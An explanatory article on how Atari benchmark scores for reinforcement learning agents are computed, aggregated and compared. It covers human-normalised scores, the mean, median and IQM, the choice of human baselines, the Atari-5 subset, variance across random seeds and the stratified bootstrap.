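# What Benchmark Scores Reveal and Conceal About Learned Representations in Reinforcement Learning Agents

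## Scores, behaviour and representations in game-playing agents

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns which actions to take by trial and error, from rewards. Many of its best-known results come from games such as Go, StarCraft and the old Atari console titles. Researchers who propose a new method usually support it with scores on a game suite, a fixed set of games used to compare results. Very different ways of playing can earn the same number of points, so a high total is not enough to show that the trained system is general or has learned how the games work, though people often read it that way.

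### The loop of observation, action and reward

An agent is a trained system that chooses actions in an environment, such as a video game. At each time step, the agent receives an observation (the picture on the screen) and chooses an action (a joystick position), and the environment returns a reward and the next observation. The reward is usually the change in the game score, as in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013). The agent's policy is the rule that maps what it has observed to an action or to a probability for each action.

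The return is the total reward that the agent collects in an episode, one play of the game from start to finish. In training, researchers mostly use a discounted version, in which later rewards count for less:

Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a point received 100 steps from now counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, of a point received now. Published scores are undiscounted, so, as Castro (2025) notes in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, they measure a different objective from the one most agents optimise.

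The standard mathematical description of the environment is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything that bears on the future, so an optimal policy can ignore the past. In a partially observed Markov decision process, the agent sees an observation that depends on the state instead of the state itself, so the best action may also depend on earlier observations.

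Atari games are partially observed. A single frame of Pong, for example, shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so researchers usually give the agent the last four frames at once. Castro found that changing the number of stacked frames, or the number of frames the agent skips between decisions, had a large effect on performance. He takes this as a sign that the games, as presented to the agent, are not fully observed. Partial observation makes it more important to examine what an agent has learned, because the agent must use the recent past to infer some of the information that the current screen doesn't show.

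### From pixels to action values

The deep Q-network, or DQN, is the system that made Atari scores famous. It rests on a quantity called the action value. Q*(s, a) is the largest expected return that any policy can achieve after taking action a in situation s. An agent that knew these values would need no further strategy, since it could always take the action with the highest one. The values also satisfy a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

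Q*(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ · max Q*(s′, a′) ]

where s′ is the next situation and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. In words, the value of an action now is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action next.

DQN uses a neural network to estimate Q*. The 2013 version played seven games. In 2015, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues used a larger network and 49 games in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. A preprocessing step turns each frame into an 84 × 84 grid of brightness values and stacks four of these grids, so the input is 28,224 numbers. Three convolutional layers slide small filters across the image and respond to local patterns. A further layer of 512 units combines the results, and the output layer estimates the value of each of the 4 to 18 actions that the game allows.

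To train the network, the program plays the game, mostly taking the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one. It stores its experience and repeatedly draws random samples from it. For each sample, it adjusts the network's weights to shrink the squared difference between Q(s, a) and the target r + γ · max Q(s′, a′). It computes the target with an older copy of the weights to keep learning stable. During training, the researchers cut every positive reward to at most 1 and every negative one to at least −1, so that the same settings would work across games. This creates another small gap between training and score, because the agent can't distinguish small rewards from large ones, even though they count differently in the final score.

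The objective contains no term for balls, paddles or enemies. If the network learns to track them, it does so because tracking them helps it predict reward. The 2015 paper includes an example from Pong that looks very much like tracking. While the ball approaches the agent's paddle, the value estimates for all actions are about 0.7. As the ball gets closer, the estimate for "up" stays high and the estimate for "down" falls to −0.9, because moving down would now lose the point. However, a network that followed some other part of the screen whose position correlates with the ball's would produce the same estimates.

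The agent's scores were uneven across games. In 2013 it averaged 20 points at Pong, where an expert human got −3, but only 1,705 at the submarine game Seaquest, where the human got 28,010. In 2015 it scored above 75% on 29 of the 49 games, on a scale where random play is 0% and a professional human tester is 100%.

### The Arcade Learning Environment

Nearly all of this work uses the software introduced in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012). It connects learning programs to Stella, an emulator of the 1977 Atari 2600 console, which has 128 bytes of working memory. The software sends the program the screen, 160 pixels wide and 210 high, at 60 frames per second of play. It accepts 18 joystick actions and computes the reward, typically as the difference in score between frames. Bellemare and colleagues wanted to test general competence on varied games designed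 by outsiders, and they proposed that researchers tune a method on a few games and then evaluate it on others. They tuned on five games and tested on fifty. On each test game, the agent trained for 5,000 episodes and then played 500 more, without learning, for the score. The agent had therefore already trained on each test game when it was scored, although the researchers had not used that game to tune the method. Researchers still normally train and test agents on the same game.

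### General algorithms and general agents

Mnih and colleagues wrote in 2015 that they had set out to create a single algorithm for a varied range of tasks. They succeeded to a striking degree, since the architecture, learning procedure and settings were the same for every game. But they trained a separate network for each of the 49 games, so the experiment doesn't show how the Pong network would perform at the brick-breaking game Breakout. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) presented the work to the public as a "general purpose learning agent", where "general" applies to the learning procedure rather than to any of the trained agents.

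The same distinction applies to agents developed after DQN. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reusing a learning algorithm from reusing trained weights. Its example of reusing an algorithm is DreamerV3, which handles more than 150 tasks with one training configuration but learns a new model and policy for each. Its examples of reusing weights include Gato, a single network that plays Atari games, controls robots and produces text. Luo, Li and colleagues add that sharing weights across many games does not by itself show transfer to a game outside the training set, which has to be tested separately.

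Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model for All Tasks*, trained one agent, ScaleZero, on 26 Atari games together and compared it with 26 specialist agents, each trained on one game. On a scale where 1 is the human reference, ScaleZero's mean score was 0.39 against 0.38 for the specialists, and its median was 0.16 against 0.21. So one set of weights can play all 26 games at roughly the specialists' level, though the lower median suggests that the gains came from a minority of games. The comparison does not show how well ScaleZero would play a game it was not trained on.

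Another, more modest kind of generality is an agent's ability to handle variations of the task on which it trained. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai et al., 2025) treats this as a goal in its own right. A person who has learned Pong does not have to start again when the paddles change colour. An agent's score on the unmodified game does not show whether it can handle such changes.

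### Reward, behaviour and encoding

It helps to separate three questions about an agent: how much reward it gets, what it does when circumstances change, and what its internal activations encode. A benchmark score measures only the reward, and even the best score in a comparison can require no skill. In their first Atari experiments, Bellemare and colleagues found that doing nothing was the best of all their simple and learned policies on Tennis, because an agent that never serves never loses a point.

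In a behavioural test, researchers change the environment and observe which cues or goals the agent's actions follow. Such a test can expose reliance on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in training but fails when the situation changes. In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to use location. Tests on pictures with the original layout could not have distinguished this rule from one that used shape. Testing an agent only on its training game has the same limitation. Blüml and colleagues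 describe a real instance of a shortcut in Pong, where agents had come to rely on the opponent's paddle.

The 2015 DQN paper makes a claim that bears on all three questions. Mnih and colleagues open by saying that, to succeed in realistic settings, agents "must derive efficient representations of the environment from high-dimensional sensory inputs" and use them to "generalize past experience to new situations". The success they report would show that their agents did both, but only if there was no other way to get the score. The new situations in their evaluation were also mostly fresh episodes of a familiar game, with varied starts and an occasional random action.

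"Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning" (Mnih et al., 2015) plots the activations of the network's last hidden layer for the game Space Invaders using t-SNE, a method designed to keep similar patterns close together. Screens that looked alike mostly landed near each other, as did some that looked different but had similar expected reward. Frames from human play formed a structure similar to that of frames from the agent's own play, which is some evidence that the representation carried over to another player's games. The plot is weak evidence of what the representation contains, however. The network computes expected reward directly from that layer, so we would expect some grouping by expected reward whether or not the layer also encodes ships, shots and bunkers.

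### Probes and interventions

A representation, in this setting, is the pattern of activations by which a network encodes its input and history. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, defines it layer by layer: for an input x, the representation at layer l is simply the output of that layer. A probe is a small separate model that someone trains to read a chosen property from those numbers. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers, because they take a measurement at many places in a network without altering it. Their linear probe has the form

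p = softmax(Wh + b)

where h is the list of activations, W is a table of weights, b is a list of offsets and p is a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum, so that the results add up to 1. Training changes W and b and leaves the network alone.

Suppose that a layer has only two units, and that the property is whether the ball in Pong is moving up or down. In the trained probe, the score for "up" is the first activation, and the score for "down" is twice the second activation minus 1. On one frame the activations are (2, 0.5), so the scores are 2 and 0, and the probability of "up" is e² / (e² + e⁰) = 7.39 / 8.39, or about 0.88. On another frame the activations are (0.5, 1.5), so the scores are 0.5 and 2, and the probability of "down" is about 0.82. If such predictions are mostly right on frames not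 used to train the probe, the ball's direction is linearly decodable from the layer. How impressive this is depends on the same probe's performance on a suitable baseline, such as an untrained network.

Linear decodability depends on how accessible information is, as well as whether it is present. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with a printout of an image file's raw bytes. The printout contains more information, but only the photograph would let a person recognise the danger in time to escape. Bellemare and colleagues report a similar case in Atari games. They gave one of their linear learners the console's memory instead of the screen, and it did no better than the learners that used images, even though the memory holds the game's state. A simple probe measures how easy the network has made it to read a property.

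A probe cannot establish that the network uses the property, which Belinkov regards as a main limitation of the method. The probe and the original network learn separately, and a property can be present in the activations without affecting the output. Researchers test for a causal effect with an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations or the environment. In the example above, an experimenter could overwrite (2, 0.5) with (0.5, 1.5) while the ball is moving up, and let the rest of the network compute its action values. If the preferred action switches from "up" to "down", something in those two numbers affected the choice. If the action stays the same, that choice did not depend on the information the probe found, at least not through this layer. Even a switch needs careful interpretation, because in a real network the same units usually carry other information, which a crude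 overwrite also changes.

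## How 57 Atari games become one number

Reward is the easiest thing to measure about a game-playing agent, but a suite of games yields dozens of rewards on different scales. To compare two agents, researchers usually combine these results into one score. The several ways of doing this can rank the agents differently.

### The case for a broad suite

Researchers have good reason to judge a method on many games. Bellemare and colleagues argued that a handful of benchmark problems cannot measure general competence, because researchers fit their methods to those problems and do not count the expert effort that a new problem would take. They wanted problems that were varied, interesting enough to resemble situations that arise in practice, and created by outsiders so that the experimenters' own ideas would not shape the test.

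Atari games meet these conditions fairly well. Companies released more than 500 games for the console, including shooters, puzzles, sports and action-adventure games, and designed them for human players. By contrast, the AI competitions of the time mostly used problems written by researchers. Bellemare and colleagues chose their test games from a Wikipedia list of 381 titles. They kept the 123 that met a few practical criteria, such as having a single-player mode, and drew 50 at random. DISCO, a learning method that tried to detect the objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the five games used for tuning but much worse on the new ones.

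Success across such a suite is therefore real evidence that an algorithm learns. If one program plays dozens of games well, with the same settings and no game-specific knowledge, and outsiders designed those games, its programmers can hardly have written the solutions into it. How the scores are averaged doesn't affect that conclusion, but it matters when researchers rank methods, which is what they mostly use the suite for. They have settled on a standard set of 57 games, although *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) found that ways of evaluating agents on Atari games had become very diverse.

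### Human-normalised scores

Raw points from different games cannot sensibly go into one average. Pong scores run from −21 to 21, while Chopper Command scores can reach 999,900, as Fan (2021) notes in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*. Bellemare and colleagues proposed rescaling each game by a range of reference scores. The version that became standard, which the 2015 DQN paper used, puts random play at 0 and the reference human at 1:

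normalised score = (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Many papers multiply the result by 100 and report a percentage.

*Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (Ma, Nabati and colleagues, 2026) reports results for several methods, including IMPALA, an established method that gathers experience from many copies of a game at once, and IMPALA-Macro, a variant that chooses four joystick actions at a time. The table shows four of the paper's 56 games as an example. The random and human scores come from *Atari-5* (Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter, 2022).

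| Game | Random | Human | IMPALA | IMPALA-Macro | IMPALA, normalised | IMPALA-Macro, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Bond | 29 | 302.8 | 1,740 | 75,060 | 6.25 | 274.04 |
| Breakout | 1.72 | 30.5 | 675.48 | 161.19 | 23.41 | 5.54 |
| Pong | −20.71 | 14.6 | 20.47 | 12.25 | 1.17 | 0.93 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,753.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

IMPALA-Macro's normalised score on James Bond is (75,060 − 29) / (302.8 − 29), or about 274. IMPALA did better on Breakout and Pong, and neither agent scored any points on Montezuma's Revenge. Yet entirely because of James Bond, IMPALA-Macro has the higher mean across the four normalised scores, 70.1 compared with 7.7 for IMPALA.

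A point in James Bond, where the human reference is 303, counts about 250 times as much as a point in Private Eye, where the reference is 69,571. This weighting affects published records. Fan's tables include GDI-H³, a method whose mean over the 57 games is 96 times the human reference. Its James Bond score is 2,267 times the reference and supplies about 41% of that mean.

### What each summary leaves out

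The mean is the sum of the normalised scores divided by the number of games. A few very high scores can determine it, while failures barely affect it. An agent that improves from random play to human level on one of 57 games raises its mean by less than 0.02. In Bellemare and colleagues' first experiments, one of the five learners, LSH, looked far better than the others on the mean, entirely because of Zaxxon, where it scored 3,365 points and the best simple baseline scored 2. In a game-by-game comparison, LSH was significantly worse than another learner, BASS, on 36 games and significantly better on only 17.

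The median is the middle score when the games are ranked by score. One extreme game cannot change the median much, but the median contains almost no information about the best and worst results. An agent's scores could fall to zero on every game below the median without changing it. Fan also worries that researchers could raise a median by tuning their method for the games nearest the middle.

The interquartile mean (IQM), a compromise between the mean and the median, drops the lowest and highest quarters of all run scores and averages the rest. It therefore uses half of the results, while the median uses only one or two. It still leaves out the games on which an agent fails completely if they make up less than a quarter of the total.

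The optimality gap measures those failures. It is 1 minus the mean score, with every score above 1 counted as 1, so an agent at or above the human reference in every game has a gap of 0. In the four-game example, the gap is 0.25 for IMPALA, which failed at one game, and 0.27 for IMPALA-Macro, which also fell slightly short at Pong.

A performance profile replaces the single number with a curve that shows, for each possible score, the share of runs that reached at least that score. Bellemare and colleagues plotted an early version, with games in place of runs, and called it a score distribution. One agent ranks above another if its curve is higher everywhere, but if the curves cross, the profile gives no overall ranking. Like the other four measures, it doesn't show which games produced which scores.

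### Two agents that swap places

Ma and colleagues report the mean, median and IQM for both agents on their full set of 56 games. The remaining rows of this table are calculated from their game-by-game scores and the Atari-5 reference scores.

| Measure | IMPALA | IMPALA-Macro |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16.55 | 18.01 |
| Median | 2.33 | 2.36 |
| IQM | 3.17 | 2.69 |
| Optimality gap (lower is better) | 0.18 | 0.15 |
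| Games on which it scored higher (3 ties) | 31 | 22 |
| Games with a normalised score of 10 or more | 14 | 10 |
| Games with a normalised score of 50 or more | 2 | 5 |

IMPALA-Macro has the higher mean but the lower IQM. Chance is not an obvious explanation, since the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap for either measure, although Ma and colleagues had only three runs per game. Their IQM averages the middle 84 of 168 runs.

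IMPALA-Macro's lead on the mean again comes from James Bond. With the Atari-5 reference scores, IMPALA-Macro's mean over the 56 games is 13.7 and IMPALA's is 10.5. Without James Bond, the means are 9.0 and 10.6, so IMPALA leads. Ma and colleagues published higher means, so they must have used different reference scores for at least one game.

IMPALA-Macro also has the smaller optimality gap, so IMPALA's higher IQM doesn't establish that the mean ranks the two agents wrongly. IMPALA-Macro scored above the human reference at Enduro, Frostbite and Venture, where IMPALA scored 0.01, 0.19 and 0.02. Those three scores are in IMPALA's bottom quarter, which the IQM mostly discards. IMPALA is therefore better on a typical game, but IMPALA-Macro has fewer near-total failures, and which agent is more general depends on how one defines the word.

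The choice of measure matters less when one method is well ahead. Ma and colleagues' own method, RL-D², uses a diffusion model to generate sequences of actions, starting from a fully masked sequence and filling it in over several steps. It came first on all three of their measures, with a mean of 31.33, a median of 4.09 and an IQM of 4.98, and it beat every other method they tested on 36 of the 56 games. These results, from May 2026, are among the newest for nearly the full suite. By the Atari-5 references, RL-D² is above human level on 51 games. It falls just short on Skiing and H.E.R.O., and far short on Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Pitfall, where it scored 0.

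### Who the human is

A normalised score depends heavily on which player's result counts as 1, and that player has varied between papers. On Seaquest, Bellemare and colleagues used a beginner who had never played an Atari game and who averaged 156 points. The expert in the 2013 DQN paper scored 28,010, and the reference score in the Atari-5 list is 42,055. Castro identifies the "human" in today's normalised scores as the professional tester from the 2015 DQN paper. However, Aitchison and colleagues took their list of average human scores from the 2020 Agent57 paper, and they note that it differs from the professional's results.

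Bellemare and colleagues had doubts about human baselines from the start. People often play without trying to maximise their score, and they bring knowledge of the world that an agent does not have. Some human scores are also much easier to beat than others. At Boxing the human reference is 12, and several agents score close to 100. At Tennis it is −8.3, so the reference player was losing. An agent that never serves finishes on 0, which gives it a normalised score of 1.53, well above the human level of 1. IMPALA, IMPALA-Macro and the much stronger MuZero all score exactly 0 at Tennis in the published tables, so all three count as better than the human.

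### Agent57 and the world records

In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 became the first agent to score above the human reference on all 57 games. The hardest games for earlier agents included Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, where a player must do many things correctly before earning any points. Agent57 builds on an earlier agent, Never Give Up, which adds an internal reward for reaching situations that are new, either within the current episode or across all of its experience. Agent57 learns a family of policies, from very exploratory to focused on the score, and adjusts which ones it uses during training.

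Its closest rival in Fan's tables is MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of the game and uses it to plan. MuZero has a higher mean (50.0 to 47.6) and a higher median (20.4 to 19.3). But it scored zero at Montezuma's Revenge, almost zero at Venture, and less than random play at Skiing and Solaris. It also fell far short of the human reference at Pitfall and Private Eye. Those six games give it an optimality gap of about 0.1, while Agent57's gap is 0. If breadth means not failing badly at any game, Agent57 was the more impressive result, though neither the mean nor the median shows it.

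Agent57's achievement has two large qualifications. First, it trained on 100 billion frames per game, which Fan converts to 52.7 years of continuous play. Second, the human reference is only an average player, so even an agent that beats it by a large margin may play well below what people can do. Agent57 beat it by only 1% at Skiing and 10% at the road-crossing game Freeway.

In 2019, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde proposed SABER, a stricter scale that replaces the average human score with the human world record and counts anything above twice the record as 2. Fan extended the set of records to all 57 games and found at least 35 that none of the best agents he reviewed had broken. Yet Agent57's mean on the world-record scale, without SABER's cap, was 1.26. A minority of very high scores lifts the mean above 1, so a reader who saw only the mean might wrongly think that the agent generally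 beats the best humans.

World records are also a flawed yardstick. Most of the evaluations that Fan compares stop an episode after 30 minutes, so an agent has no chance of matching a record that took a human many hours. Fan is also the first author of GDI, the method that leads on several of the measures he recommends. Still, his main point doesn't depend on any of the contested details. "Superhuman on all 57 games" means better than a particular set of average scores, some of them low.

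### Five games that stand in for 57

If results on a few games predict the results on the rest, the suite contains fewer independent tests than the number and variety of its games suggest. Aitchison and colleagues looked for a small set of games that could replace the full suite because they estimated that training Agent57 once on every game would cost between about $31,000 and $110,000 in cloud computing.

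They collected published results for 116 algorithms and kept the 62 that had scores for at least 40 games. They converted each normalised score, in per cent, to log₁₀(1 + score), with negative scores counted as 0, so that huge scores would not dominate. They then went through every combination of five eligible games, nearly four million of them. For each combination, they fitted a linear regression that predicts an algorithm's median over all the games from its five scores, and measured the error on algorithms that they had held out of the fit. The best combination, which they named Atari-5, was Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q*bert. The fitted formula is

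log₁₀(1 + median) ≈ 0.382 B + 0.068 D + 0.311 N + 0.124 P + 0.081 Q

where each letter is the converted score for the game with that initial. The estimate is usually within about 10% of the true median. For MuZero, for example, it gives 2,091% where the true figure is 2,041%.

Single games vary widely in how well they predict the median. Aitchison and colleagues measured this with R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a prediction no better than always guessing the average. Zaxxon alone reaches 0.90. Name This Game reaches 0.86, and its normalised score is close to the median without any adjustment. The seven games in the 2013 DQN paper together reach only 0.76. Surround has an R² of 0.002. Pong and Tennis are also nearly useless as predictors, probably because their scores have a low ceiling that most algorithms reach. Games that require a lot of exploration predict little because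 most algorithms do no better on them than random play.

Regressions on scores from the five games also explain 71.5% of the variation in converted scores across all games, and a ten-game version explains 80%. Some of this overlap is unsurprising, since the two most strongly correlated games, Alien and Ms. Pac-Man, have very similar rules and differ mainly in their graphics.

A good result on 57 games is therefore much less than 57 separate pieces of evidence. However, the correlations do not show that the games require the same skills. They are calculated across algorithms that differ in amount of training and network size, and more training or a larger network could improve play at two games that have nothing else in common. The median also hides the games that break the pattern. For instance, scores at Skiing fall as scores at Alien and Frostbite rise. Skiing awards its points only at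 the end of a run, and an agent can easily learn to race to the finish and ignore the penalties for missed flags. Atari-5 also predicts the exploration games poorly, and Aitchison and colleagues advise researchers who care about those games to test them separately. The games that add most to the suite's breadth are thus largely the ones that a typical aggregate, or a subset chosen to predict it, reflects least.

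A formula fitted to past algorithms can also fail on new ones. Aitchison and colleagues tried theirs on four algorithms from a later paper and found errors of 13% to 26%, though the ranking changed in only one place. The two agents from Ma and colleagues are a harder test. The formula predicts medians of 2.67 for IMPALA and 1.64 for IMPALA-Macro, but the published medians are 2.33 and 2.36. IMPALA-Macro happened to do badly at Q*bert and Phoenix, two of the five games the formula uses, so relying on those five would have made a near-tie look like a clear win for IMPALA.

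### Choosing the games, and reading them one by one

Many researchers have chosen their own smaller sets of three to ten games. Castro tested how much the choice matters by comparing DQN with Rainbow, which combines six improvements to DQN. He trained both methods five times on each game, computed the IQM over several sets of games, and found that their ranking could change dramatically from one set to another. This happened even though Rainbow has a much higher median in the results that Aitchison and colleagues collected, at 227% of the human reference compared with 78% for DQN.

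He concludes that researchers should put less weight on aggregate scores and analyse results game by game, asking which games a new method improves, whether those games have something in common, whether earlier papers saw the same pattern, and whether the gains survive a change of settings. Aggregates, he argues, hide what happens in individual games. He makes the same complaint about Atari-5, which is a principled choice of games but is still meant to predict a summary of performance. He would also like researchers to return to Bellemare and colleagues' split between tuning games and test games, which has become less common.

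People still have to choose between algorithms, and a large table of numbers makes them hard to compare. For that reason, Bellemare and colleagues wanted compact statistics as well as the full tables they published. With 57 games and a few runs of each, almost any method will also look good on some games, and its developers can emphasize those. Committing to an aggregate in advance makes such selective reporting harder. Castro himself needed an aggregate, the IQM, to show that the ranking changes.

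Aitchison and colleagues prove that a weighted sum of scores, with no negative weights, never ranks an algorithm below one that it equals or beats on every game. The same is true of the median and the IQM. Reasonable summaries can therefore disagree only when each algorithm wins on at least one game, and no formula can settle which wins should count for more. Fan recommends reporting both the mean and the median because they serve different purposes. It seems sensible to also publish the individual scores whenever the summaries conflict. For IMPALA and IMPALA-Macro, most of the conflict comes from James Bond, Enduro, Frostbite and Venture.

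## How random runs and hidden settings change Atari scores

A ranking can change with the choice of aggregate, but also with chance and with how researchers set up the game. Training the same algorithm twice on the same game can produce agents with very different scores.

Atari 100k, a benchmark of how quickly algorithms learn, is the best-documented case. An agent gets 100,000 steps on each of 26 games. A step normally lasts four frames, so the agent plays for just under two hours per game, compared with about 38 days in the usual 200-million-frame evaluation. Because the agent has so little experience, a lucky or unlucky start can greatly change its final score.

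### SimPLe and Rainbow

Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019). Their method, SimPLe, trains a neural network to predict how the game will respond to each action, then trains a policy entirely on play that this network generates. They reported that SimPLe beat Rainbow, DQN's successor, when both had 100,000 steps. The result looked like evidence that an agent learns much faster with a model of its world.

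Kaiser and colleagues tuned Rainbow for the comparison on only one game, Pong, and trained each version for up to 1 million steps, ten times the benchmark's limit. For three settings, they chose the values Rainbow already used for runs of 50 million steps. With those values, Rainbow gathers 20,000 steps of experience before it starts to learn, a fifth of the Atari 100k budget, and then updates its network only once every four steps.

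In *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) adjusted Rainbow for short training. Their version starts learning after 1,600 steps, updates at every step, and uses the rewards from 20 steps of play, instead of 3, before relying on its own estimate of later rewards. Their appendix also lists a smaller network and a higher learning rate. The retuned Rainbow matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 steps, and by 100,000 steps its median was roughly 25% higher. It did better on 16 of the 26 games in their table, although they report 17 in the text. The choice of aggregate matters here too, because SimPLe has the higher mean normalised score in that table, 0.36 to 0.29.

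Van Hasselt and colleagues had expected Rainbow to be competitive because, like DQN, it learns repeatedly from stored experience. For situations the agent has already seen, this replay is as good as a perfect model, so the agent should not learn more from an imperfect learned model that starts from the same situations. They still thought learned models could help in other ways, such as planning ahead from the current position. In a separate study, *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, Kielak (2020) retuned Rainbow and found no clear winner between it and SimPLe, which took more than three weeks to train. SimPLe's original lead was therefore weak evidence for the value of a learned model, because much of that lead came from Rainbow's settings.

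### One hundred runs per game

Van Hasselt and colleagues had trained their agent five times on each game. Most Atari 100k papers of the period used three or five runs, and a few used 10 or 20. To find out how much such results depend on luck, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained six algorithms 100 times on each of the 26 games, or 15,600 runs in total. The algorithms were the two retuned Rainbows (van Hasselt and colleagues' version, called DER, and Kielak's, called OTR), CURL, SPR and two variants of DrQ.

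They then simulated a typical paper's evaluation by drawing a few of the 100 runs at random for each algorithm and computing the median normalised score, and repeated this 100,000 times. The medians varied widely. With five runs per game, the 95% interval for SPR's lead over DrQ ran from −0.09 to 0.18, so a single experiment could easily have put either one ahead. When they compared SPR with itself, the two medians could differ by 20% even with 100 runs on each side. Using the median, they needed about 25 runs per game to reliably detect an algorithm that was truly 25% better than SPR, and about 100 to detect one that was 10% better.

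Small samples also bias the median. SPR's expected median from five runs differed from the 100-run value by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's average lead over the standard-settings variant of DrQ. The IQM has far narrower intervals and is much less biased. SPR's expected IQM from three runs was within 0.006 of the 100-run value, compared with 0.05 for the median.

Some published rankings appear to reverse in the larger sample. OTR's published median was higher than DER's, but the larger sample suggests that DER may be better. CURL had also appeared to beat DER, but Agarwal and colleagues found strong support for the opposite ranking. CURL's developers had evaluated each agent ten times during training and reported the highest result. If measurement errors follow a bell curve, the highest of ten measurements is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value. When Agarwal and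 colleagues scored DER the same way, its results were far above those reported for CURL.

The paper on SUNRISE, another method, reported the best of eight configurations for each game. Agarwal and colleagues imitated this by giving DER a setting that had no effect on training, then picking the value with the best score for each game. This selection alone accounted for much of SUNRISE's apparent advantage over DER.

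The problem also occurs with longer training. On Procgen, a suite of 16 games with randomly generated levels, UCB-DrAC's developers had claimed an improvement over an earlier method, PLR, but Agarwal and colleagues estimated only a 40–50% chance that it beats PLR on a randomly chosen game. Reusing the same random seeds does not solve the problem. Two sets of 100 DER runs with identical seeds had only weakly correlated scores, because calculations on graphics processors are not perfectly repeatable. Even if they were, a result that holds for one set of seeds may not hold for another.

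### The stratified bootstrap

Few laboratories can do 100 runs per game, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend that researchers report the uncertainty in the runs they have, using the stratified bootstrap. This method treats the observed scores as a stand-in for all the scores the algorithm might have produced, and estimates how much the aggregate score would vary if someone repeated the experiment.

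Suppose that an algorithm has three runs on each of two games, with these normalised scores:

- Game A: 0.2, 0.4, 0.9
- Game B: 1.0, 1.1, 1.5

The mean of all six scores is 0.85. A program simulates a repeat of the experiment by drawing three scores at random from game A's list, putting each one back before drawing the next, and doing the same for game B. One repeat might give 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9 for A and 1.0, 1.0 and 1.5 for B, with a mean of 0.87. Another might give 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 for A and 1.0, 1.1 and 1.1 for B, with a mean of 0.67. The program repeats this thousands of times (Agarwal and colleagues used 50,000), sorts the means, and discards the lowest and highest 2.5%. In this example, the remaining means run from 0.65 to 1.05, which is the 95% confidence interval. The same procedure works for a median or an IQM.

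"Stratified" means that the program resamples each game's runs separately, so every imaginary experiment contains equal numbers of runs from both games. The interval reflects chance differences between training runs but not the choice of games. When Agarwal and colleagues also resampled the games, the intervals became much wider.

The method also needs enough runs. Agarwal and colleagues checked it against 200 runs of DER and found that the intervals were reliable with about ten runs per game but too narrow with three. Intervals for a single game are less reliable because they are estimated without pooling data across the suite, and on many games they were still too narrow with 30 runs. This makes it harder to follow Castro's advice to read results game by game. For example, *NASDAQ* (2026) gives an interval for each game from five runs. SPR's average score on Bank Heist is 180, with an interval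 of 34 to 432, and even that wide range probably understates the uncertainty.

These tools are now common. *From Observations to Events* (2026) reports bootstrap intervals for four aggregates, along with performance profiles and probabilities of improvement. But some papers still compare methods using very few runs. *MHWA* (2026), which trains agents on recorded Atari play, compares its IQM of 0.884 from three runs with another method's published 0.833.

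### BBF and its successors

Scores on Atari 100k have risen enormously since the dispute over SimPLe. Han, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *MINT*, collected these human-normalised results:

| Method | Runs per game | Median | IQM | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DER | 100 | 0.189 | 0.183 | 0.350 |
| SPR | 100 | 0.396 | 0.337 | 0.616 |
| EfficientZero | 3 | 1.116 | 1.020 | 1.945 |
| BBF | 50 | 0.883 | 1.034 | 2.232 |

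BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster") is a 2023 agent that combines a much larger network with several techniques that keep it learning from little data, including periodic resets of some of its layers. The 95% interval for its IQM runs from 0.999 to 1.070, so its advantage over DER is far too large to be luck. Whether BBF is better than EfficientZero, which learns a model of the game, is much less certain, because EfficientZero has only three runs per game and leads on the median.

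*Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, November 2026) tested two ways of making BBF five times larger. MeanQ-BBF trains five copies of the network and averages their value estimates, while Scaled BBF widens the single network. With five runs per game, the IQM was 0.96 for MeanQ-BBF, 0.84 for ordinary BBF and 0.72 for Scaled BBF. MeanQ-BBF used about eight times as much computing time as ordinary BBF, and Scaled BBF about fourteen times.

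BBF's 0.84 here is well below the 1.03 in the table above. To save computing time, Feigenbaum and colleagues made two network updates per step of play, while BBF does best with eight. They compared agents trained under the same restriction, and MeanQ-BBF's 0.96 is not a new record.

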